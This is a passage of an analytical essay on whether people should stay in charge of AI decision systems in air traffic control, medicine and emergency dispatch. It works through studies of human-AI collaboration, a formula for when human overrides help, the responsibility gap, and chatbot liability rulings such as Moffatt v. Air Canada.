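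Later systems moved from answering questions to acting. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Andriuškevičius and Sun connected LLMs to an air traffic simulator and let them resolve conflicts without human intervention. The program could look up the traffic, send commands to aircraft and consult lessons from earlier runs. The best version solved all but one of 120 scenarios, some with four aircraft, and explained its choices in writing. This was a strong result for 2024, and current models would probably do better. But with one failure in 120, the true failure rate could still be about 4%, which would be far too high for real traffic.

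That program sent its commands straight to the simulator. A system that gave pilots clearances by radio would also have to speak intelligibly, recognise the readback and detect errors in it. The pilot would hear the same voice in every case, but how far the system replaced the controller would depend on who chose the clearance and whether the controller was listening. If the controller chose the clearance and the software only read it out, the system would be at EASA's level 2A at most. If the software chose it, the system would be at 2B if the controller listened, and at 3A if the controller turned to other work and waited for an alert.

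A controller who only listens hears a wrong altitude at the same moment as the pilot, and can only correct it before the aircraft has moved far. If the system showed the text a few seconds before speaking it, the controller could stop the clearance. But this arrangement is level 6 on the older scale, and a controller busy with another aircraft would let the mistake through.

### The FAA's new tool

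On 15 September 2026, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a dinner of the National Artificial Intelligence Association that AI would come to air traffic control as "a slow roll into the airspace". *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the secretary said AI would give controllers information, and summarizes his message as a promise to assist controllers and not replace them.

Six days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington's three main airports. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It looks for congestion early enough for staff to change schedules and routes hours or days ahead, as Ryan reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026).

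The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short fact sheet, describes SMART as a "planning layer" that produces forecasts and recommendations. It mentions no conversation with controllers or pilots, and no other description the FAA has published presents SMART as a dialogue system. The "potential conflicts" that the fact sheet says SMART identifies are mainly clashes between planned schedules, routes and airport capacity. Controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

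*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the AI output and forward recommendations to the national command center in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities. Local management then decides whether to follow them. An Ars Technica report, quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), instead says that local controllers make this decision. If the decision belongs to management, controllers cannot refuse a plan and have to handle the traffic it produces.

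Duffy's promise holds for the separation of aircraft, since SMART takes no part in it. It is harder to tell whether people also decide how traffic flows. The specialists and managers have the authority to reject a recommendation, and usually have hours to do so. By the FAA's count, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by November, fewer than four a day, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The FAA's figures don't include the recommendations that staff rejected, so nobody outside can check whether people are deciding how traffic flows. Several layers of review can also be weaker than they look if each reviewer assumes that another has done the checking.

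### The objections in Congress

Most of the criticism has been about how the FAA introduced SMART. The controllers' union, NATCA, said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of the tool (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*).

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the tool. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test report and knew of no effort to train staff (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Several sources had told them that frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. They also objected to the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025.

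The lawmakers wanted to know how SMART would perform in severe weather or during an equipment outage, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). One critic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, had said a week earlier that a conversation with the FAA's head eased some concerns (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

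None of this is evidence that SMART is unsafe. A bad forecast would normally cause delays first, and controllers would still keep the aircraft apart. But a bad recommendation could send more traffic into a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle, so the question about training is fair even for a planning tool.

The FAA announced on 10 November that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en-route centers, without addressing lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If that evaluation began at launch, the expansion came on day 50, which is hard to reconcile with a slow rollout. Two weeks later, House Democrats again asked for details of testing, training and oversight, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

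### Supporting the reasoning instead of recommending

Both SMART and the single-option software give people a finished answer to accept or reject. Software can instead help with the earlier steps and leave the answer to the person. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in a study of 32 professional pilots from four German airlines.

The pilots had to decide where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. Many airlines teach a fixed sequence for this: establish the facts, list the options, weigh risks and benefits, and only then decide. A recommendation comes at the end of this sequence, so the pilot has to work backwards to check it. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, continuous support, starts during normal flight. A tablet lists the surrounding airports and highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway, so that the pilot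 can prepare a plan before anything goes wrong. In an emergency, the highlights change to fit the situation, because a 16-knot crosswind that may not matter normally can be critical after an engine failure.

Each pilot flew three scenarios in a simulator with one of four versions of the software. In the third scenario, Hamburg airport had closed, and the software's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. This was a trap, because all other flights bound for Hamburg would go there too, and the software didn't take traffic into account.

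| Version | During normal flight | In the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Plain table of airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlighted problems | Highlights adapted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlighted problems | Up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

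Only the group that received recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group without AI. The two pilots in that group who thought of the traffic had ignored the recommendations and started from their own ideas.

The study is weaker evidence that continuous support is better than recommendations. With eight pilots in each group, a difference between six and three could easily be due to chance (P ≈ .31, Fisher's exact test). Highlights can also mislead. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway perfectly usable.

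Recommendations didn't save time compared with continuous support either. After an engine failure, pilots with both kinds of help decided about two minutes faster than those without AI. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the result was borderline (P = .07). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. The others had to check it from scratch. The advantage shrank when an emergency didn't fit the preparation, and in the Hamburg scenario, which wasn't urgent, pilots took about equally long with each version.

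In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the software was most useful for giving them a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the version without AI did. Seventeen pilots were in favour of recommendations and 11 were against. The pilots were less curious about how the AI worked than about what it had counted, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve.

The pilots used a tablet they couldn't talk to and flew alone, whereas airliners have two pilots who check each other. One of them said that a captain who wants an honest opinion lets the first officer speak first, rather than saying "I think that airport is great." A dialogue system could do the same by asking the pilot for a choice and then pointing out what it overlooks, such as the queue of aircraft heading for Hanover. Air traffic controllers have had something similar for years, though without the conversation.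 Some conflict probes let them enter an altitude change they are considering and see whether it would cause a new conflict before they tell the pilot.

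## The argument that a person with the system decides better than the system alone

The usual reason for keeping a person in charge is that two judgements seem safer than one. A dispatcher may hear a gasp that the software missed, and a doctor may notice that a suggested dose is ten times too high. As an argument against replacing people, this has three premises:

1. The system makes errors that matter.
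2. The person corrects enough of those errors.
3. The person doesn't spoil more right answers than they rescue wrong ones.

If all three are true, a person working with the system makes fewer errors than the system would alone. This is easy to confuse with the claim that doctors do better with the software than without it, which matters to a clinic thinking of buying an assistant. Far fewer studies have measured whether a doctor improves on the software, which a clinic needs to know before letting it work alone.

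### Corrections and wrong overrides

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. Together, the person and the system get a case wrong if the system errs and the person doesn't correct it, or if the system is right and the person overrides it. Their error rate is therefore *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*. This is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*.

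Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and the person corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 4% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors. The person corrects 30 of them and leaves 20, but also replaces 38 of the 950 right answers with wrong ones. Although the person corrects most of the system's errors, the total rises from 50 to 58, and the error rate from 5% to 5.8%.

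The person does harm in this example because the system's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overriding even a small share of the right ones can add more errors than the person corrects. The person needs to be more restrained about overriding a system when it is more accurate.

| System's error rate | Wrong override rate above which the person does harm, if they correct 60% of errors |
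|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

In practice, *c* and *o* change with the system. The errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot, which lowers *c*, but people also learn to override a good system less often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans with software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, and by the second year, 12%.

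An organisation can check the condition without knowing the system's overall error rate. It only has to review the cases in which the person changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and see whether most of the changes were corrections. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's data, when radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged, radiologist and software agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of those overrides may have been false alarms. But treatment can dissolve a clot in that time, and patients who had a second scan probably weren't typical.

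The study of skin disease questions by Chanda and colleagues gives enough detail to calculate all three rates. The LLM was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (*e* = 12.5%). The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those 92 (*c* = 34%) and wrong in 67 of the 644 where the LLM was right (*o* = 10.4%). With the LLM's help, the doctors were therefore wrong 17.4% of the time, much less often than on their own but more often than the LLM alone.

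In 61 of the 67 cases where the LLM was right but the final decision was wrong, the doctor had kept a wrong answer after seeing the LLM's right one. All 31 corrections of the LLM's errors came from doctors who had given the right answer before they saw the LLM's. In the 44 decisions where doctor and LLM both started out wrong, no doctor found the right answer. These doctors corrected the LLM's errors by relying on what they already knew, and hardly at all by inspecting its output.

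The questions were multiple-choice and the doctors had no patient to examine, so they were unlikely to have information the LLM lacked. But the LLM was fairly weak. GPT-5, given the same kind of sources, answered 93% of a larger set of these questions correctly, so the doctors would have had fewer errors to correct with it.

### When a missed emergency costs more than a false alarm

The formula counts all errors equally. If the 30 errors corrected in the first example were all missed emergencies, and the 38 added were all false alarms, the person did a great deal of good despite raising the error rate. The condition therefore has to weight errors by the harm they do. If a missed emergency does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the person helps if *M* × (misses corrected − misses caused) is greater than *F* × (false alarms caused − false alarms corrected).

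The imagined police line receives 100,000 calls a year, of which 100 are emergencies. In this example, the system transfers 90 of the emergencies, misses ten and, for simplicity, raises no false alarms. A supervisor checks every call the system keeps, again correcting 60% of errors and wrongly overriding 4% of right decisions. The supervisor therefore catches six of the missed emergencies but needlessly transfers about 4,000 ordinary calls. If a missed emergency does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary transfer, catching six prevents as much harm as 6,000 unnecessary transfers would do, so the supervisor is worth having. At a ratio of 500, the harm prevented equals only 3,000 unnecessary transfers, and the supervisor does more harm than good.

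The result changes again if the supervisor can also cancel transfers. At the same 4% rate, they would wrongly cancel 3.6 of the 90 transfers that the system got right, which reduces the net gain from six emergencies to 2.4. That gain justifies up to 2,400 transfers, so it no longer justifies the 4,000 needed to achieve it.

It may therefore be best to let a supervisor add transfers but not cancel them. If the system raises many false alarms, as Copenhagen's did, nobody could stop the unnecessary ambulances under this rule. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else those ambulances would have been doing.

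### Experiments that tested people, AI and both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

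People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows both patterns. The kind of participants, the AI's accuracy and the screen layout were the same for each task.

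| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. With hotel reviews, people were only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If this explanation is right, the second and third premises tend to be true for people who could do the job well without the system, but not for those who need it most.

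The experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but the same pattern appears with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers are probably wrong. However, it would take a consistent bias to produce the same pattern as the earlier analysis, which people carried out on almost entirely different studies.

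These averages cover very different tasks, and the results varied too much to predict what will happen in a particular dispatch centre. The averages also come almost entirely from systems in which the AI gives its input and a person then makes the final decision, an arrangement used in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. Only three experiments in that analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though the experiments that divided it may also have differed in other ways.

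Writing is another partial exception. In the 2024 analysis, the combination of person and system did significantly better at creating content than at choosing between options. A small hospital study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, also found a benefit from the combination in explanations of end-of-life care. Thirty healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of the texts. An estimated 85.4% of scores were 4 or higher for AI drafts that doctors had revised, compared with 64.6% for texts by doctors alone and 53.3% for texts by AI alone. The evidence is therefore better for a dialogue system that drafts messages for a clinician than for one that offers a diagnosis to accept or reject, although the doctors who revised AMIE's already good drafts often failed to improve them.

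### Doctors with an LLM, and the LLM without them

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known medical result against the argument. In a trial in late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

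The last figure comes from only three runs through the cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and about a third of those given GPT-4 had used an LLM at most once. The doctors may have written worse prompts than the researchers did.

A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), tested this with a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. Seventy doctors used it on the same kind of cases, and it compared its assessment with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and commented on both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

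Better design therefore removed most of the gap, but doctors still didn't outperform the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis. Combining two judgements helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, so an AI that is influenced by the doctor's first guess is less able to correct it.

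Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open questions about how to manage five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. But *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, reports that the doctors with GPT-4 took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the Spanish consultations with a listening assistant, Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between assisted doctors and the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 3.44, so either could have been considerably better.

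Newer models have weakened the first premise. An OpenAI reasoning model outperformed two experienced doctors on real emergency cases, using only the records available at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with five AI systems on 150 primary care cases. Graders rated 20.7% of the doctors' answers as poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% to 14.0% for the AI systems.

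If doctors working with the best of those systems corrected a third of its poor answers, as doctors did in Chanda's study, they would do more harm than good by spoiling more than about 1.7% of its good ones. The doctors in Chanda's study spoiled 10.4%. The comparison is rough, because a poor answer in one study isn't the same as a wrong answer in the other, but the gap between 1.7% and 10.4% is large.

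Some doctors may also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. epocrates summarises a 2026 argument that AI alone may outperform a person working with AI, partly because this aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. That would raise *o* for experts, the people organisations most want as supervisors.

The trials have an important weakness as evidence about replacing people, because the LLM tested "alone" still relied on people's work. In Goh's trial, clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. In the Oxford trial, models did far better with a written case than with a person describing it, which shows how much can be lost in gathering the facts.

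With a real patient, both *e* and *c* are therefore likely to be higher than in these trials. The system makes more mistakes because it has less complete information, and a doctor who can see the patient's grey face or feel a rigid abdomen can correct more of them than one who reads only the transcript. AMIE did take histories from real patients, but only after clinic staff had screened out emergencies.

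### CPR instructions from a machine

In emergency dispatch, evidence against the argument comes from ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches bystanders through resuscitation. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes the study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2026. The researchers first tested general AI models on simulated emergencies. The models covered an average of 90% of the basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, but only 70% of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The researchers then built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials to fill these gaps.

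They compared ChatCPR's instructions with those that dispatchers had given in 12 real 911 calls.

| | ChatCPR | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | 100% | 85% |
| Advanced steps | 99% | 63% |

The gap on advanced steps is too wide to dismiss. Software has an obvious advantage at reciting a known procedure in full because stress doesn't affect it. The dispatchers were also doing other work during these calls, which explains part of the gap.

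But these were recordings, so no caller had to follow ChatCPR's instructions. A caller might have asked it to repeat itself, pressed in the wrong place or stopped because they heard a rib crack. The advanced steps also take time to explain, and a checklist doesn't show whether explaining them delayed the first compression. A perfect score on 12 calls is still compatible with missing a basic step in up to 22% of calls. Dispatchers had given CPR instructions in all of these calls, so the comparison can't show how ChatCPR would handle callers whose relative has only fainted.

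The study also had no group of dispatchers working with ChatCPR, so it gives no direct evidence about *c* or *o*. Christopher Horvat, a co-author, says that the goal is "to raise the floor of performance, not to replace trained professionals". A dispatcher could recognise the arrest and send the ambulance, then listen for trouble while ChatCPR gives the instructions. This kind of division of labour did better in the 2026 analysis. A trial with dispatchers and actors at a manikin could compare this arrangement with ChatCPR alone by measuring the depth and rate of compressions and the time to the first one.

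### Results from clinics and a call centre

The best evidence that assistance helps comes from routine clinical practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. One group of clinicians had AI Consult, the note-checking LLM that Agweyu and colleagues later tested in almost the same form. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which group they came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

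Clinicians at first ignored many good alerts. In the first month, those who could see the serious alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues whose alerts the system logged but did not show them. Penda then arranged coaching, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help and told clinicians how they compared with others. Clinicians then acted on more alerts. They also seem to have learned from the tool, because the share of visits that triggered a serious alert fell from 45% to 35%.

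The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues used no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to follow the LLM's advice. Experts still judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often when clinicians had the LLM (adjusted odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). Treatment failure did not differ significantly, with an adjusted estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients and a range from 13 fewer to one more. A real but small benefit would fit both studies. The trial's clinics already audited their care regularly, so the same tool might help more where care is worse.

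Both Penda studies compared clinicians who had the LLM with clinicians who didn't. They support using the software, but they don't show that a clinician with the LLM does better than the LLM alone, because neither study had patients whom the LLM treated by itself. The LLM couldn't have done so in its existing form, since it worked from what clinicians wrote after talking to and examining the patient. In a case reported by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect. She credits the tool and says she would have missed it on any other day, but the tool had no way to listen to the child's heart.

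In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an LLM that suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. With access to the LLM, they solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality.

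The small loss among the best agents resembles the results with doctors in that a person who is better than the system can do worse by following it. This study also had no group in which the software worked alone. Speed is a poor measure of performance on a bank's fraud line, where an agent who closes calls faster may miss the customer who is repeating a fraudster's script. The results are good evidence that an assistant can pass on some of what experienced agents know to new ones, which would be useful on a high-risk line too.

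### When no person is available

In both the formula and the trials, a person is there to check the system. In practice, there is often no one available, because every dispatcher is busy or the next free appointment is a month away. A rule that a person must handle every case then makes some people wait, and the comparison should include the harm from waiting.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system alone mishandles 5% of emergency calls and a dispatcher working with it mishandles 2%. But dispatchers answer only 90% of calls in time, and half of the remaining callers come to harm. If a dispatcher has to take every call, 6.8% of calls are mishandled or end in harm because of the delay (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%), compared with 5% for the system alone. At these rates, requiring a dispatcher gives worse results than using the system alone if more than about 6% of calls aren't answered in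 time.

A third arrangement, in which dispatchers take every call they can and the system handles the rest, does better than either. Its rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5%, or 2.3%. The New Orleans emergency service says it uses its system for crash calls in a similar way, as a backup when operators are busy. Even where the argument that a person improves the decision is sound, it supports connecting callers to a person when one is free, but it doesn't justify leaving other calls unanswered.

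The shortage of professionals can be far more severe than on a busy evening at a dispatch centre. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. If a doctor there had to approve each answer, most people would get no answer. But the same paper reports that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so more access to poor advice, from a person or a machine, would not have saved them.

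A patient who can't see a doctor for a month can still search the web, ask a pharmacist or go to an emergency department. Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* that many go to an emergency department out of caution. Comparing a chatbot with no help at all therefore makes it look better than it is. It should have to beat what patients already do, which the older models in the Oxford trial failed to do.

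False reassurance is the main way a system can be worse than waiting. Someone told a lump is probably harmless may cancel the appointment at which a doctor would have examined it. A clinic can limit this risk by using the system to find reasons to bring an appointment forward, while every patient keeps their place in the queue. This is the same one-way rule as for the police supervisor, with the roles reversed.

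The number of available people isn't fixed either. An authority that installs a system to take overflow calls may find it easier to leave vacancies unfilled, because no call goes unanswered. If dispatchers reached only half of the calls in the example, the rate of mishandled calls would rise from 2.3% to 3.5%. The authority could cap the share of emergency calls the system may take before installing it, and then publish the actual share each month.

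## The argument from responsibility and from access to a person

Even if a dialogue system made fewer mistakes than any dispatcher, many people would object to letting it decide who gets an ambulance. They think somebody has to answer for such a decision, and that a machine can't. Answering for a decision means explaining it, accepting blame if it was careless, compensating the people it harmed and correcting whatever can still be corrected. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

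1. Somebody must be able to answer for every grave decision.
2. A machine can't answer for anything.
3. Only whoever made a decision can answer for it.

If all three are true, a person has to make every grave decision, however accurate machines become.

The demand that somebody answer for a decision is hard to reject, as long as it doesn't mean that somebody is always to blame. If a careful dispatcher misjudges a misleading call, the family still deserves an explanation, even if nobody is at fault.

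It is also hard to see how a machine could answer for its mistakes. A chatbot can write an apology, but it has no money and loses nothing if people blame it. Legislators could make software a legal person with its own assets, as they did with companies. The European Parliament raised this idea in 2017 for the most advanced robots, but it never became law. Those assets could compensate an injured patient, but people would still have to provide the money, explain the error and change the software.

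People rarely state the premise that only the maker of a decision can answer for it, although the argument fails without it.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the best-known defence of that premise. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is held responsible for what it does. But nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so Matthias concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator is morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", harm for which nobody is responsible.

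Whether this follows depends on what people need to predict. The authority behind the imagined police line can't know which caller its system will misunderstand, but it can learn from tests that the system misses about one in ten emergencies. If it then puts the system into service, it has chosen to accept those misses and can answer for that choice. Drug makers are in a similar position, since they know roughly how often a side effect occurs but not which patient will have it.

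A gap in responsibility remains when no reasonable test would have revealed the failure, because nobody deserves blame. The law can still make somebody pay for the harm. An organisation that skipped the tests can't use this excuse.

Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. Most LLM products don't change with every conversation, but suppliers often replace the underlying model, and tests of the old model are then weak evidence of how the new one behaves. An organisation that wants to take responsibility for its system has to repeat the tests after each replacement.

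### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The second, tracing, requires its results to always be traceable to at least one human involved in its design or operation who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

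Neither condition requires a person in each conversation. The police line would meet the tracking condition if its system was responding to what the authority cares about when it transferred a caller who heard an intruder. It would fail if the system had learned mainly to keep calls short. The line would meet the tracing condition if a named official had approved the threshold for transfers, knew how many emergencies the system missed, and accepted responsibility for them. A supervisor with too many conversations to follow could be in the control room all day without giving anyone meaningful control.

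Tracing is harder when several organisations are involved. One company trains the model, another builds the telephone product and the authority writes the instructions. Each may understand only its own part, in which case nobody meets the condition. The authority can reduce this problem by buying a product only if the supplier shares its test results.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on whether an organisation is responsible for its chatbot concerns an airline ticket. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot's reply stated that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that stated the opposite, that the airline does not accept such requests after travel.

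Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check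 one part of a website against another.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

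The tribunal made two $10 errors in its calculations, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88. Anyone can find these errors and see who made them because the tribunal published its reasoning under the name of the member who decided the case.

No employee took part in the chat, yet the airline had to explain itself and pay. The case is a counterexample to the premise that only the maker of a decision can answer for it. It has limited reach because a small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and money can make up for a lost discount far better than for a death.

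### Later cases

In December 2025, a Chinese court decided in favour of the company behind a general chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how a Mr Liang asked the chatbot about university admissions. It gave him wrong information about a campus and insisted on it when he objected. It also promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

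The court held that the promise bound nobody, because an AI system has no legal status of its own in China and the company had not used the chatbot to make such an offer. The company had also warned users about errors and taken the usual technical measures to prevent them, and Liang had suffered no actual harm. The court added that providers must meet higher standards in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

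The two rulings can be reconciled. Air Canada sets its own fares, so a customer can reasonably expect its chatbot to state them correctly, whereas the company in Hangzhou had no special authority on university campuses. A clinic with a booking bot or a bank with a fraud line is closer to Air Canada's position. Both courts also treated the company as the party that had to defend itself.

In June 2026, a Munich court went further and treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own statements. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, as Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports. The court issued a temporary injunction and rejected the argument that users could check the summaries. Google has announced an appeal. Since January 2026, California law has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing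 that it caused the harm autonomously.

An organisation can answer for its system only while it exists and has money. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors and agreed in January 2026 to settle with several of the families. By October it was bankrupt, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy needn't wipe out every claim, but people with unpaid claims may have to share the remaining assets with other creditors. A hospital or emergency centre could protect patients by requiring its suppliers to carry insurance.

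### Clinician, clinic and developer

Courts have decided few cases about injuries from medical chatbots, so as of 2026, older rules mostly determine how liability is divided. These rules differ between countries but usually follow a similar pattern.

| Who | What they usually answer for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Care below the standard of a competent professional | Prescribing ten times the right dose because the software suggested it |
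| Clinic or hospital | Its employees' negligence, and its own choices about software, training and staffing | Giving one doctor more drafts to approve than anyone could read |
| Developer | A defective product, or careless design and testing | Selling a triage bot that ignores chest pain |

More than one party can be liable for the same injury. The clinician can be negligent either for following a wrong suggestion or for rejecting a right one.

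The developer's share of responsibility is the least settled. The Hangzhou court classified generative AI as a service, so an injured person has to prove that the provider was at fault. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not a purely financial loss such as Moffatt's.

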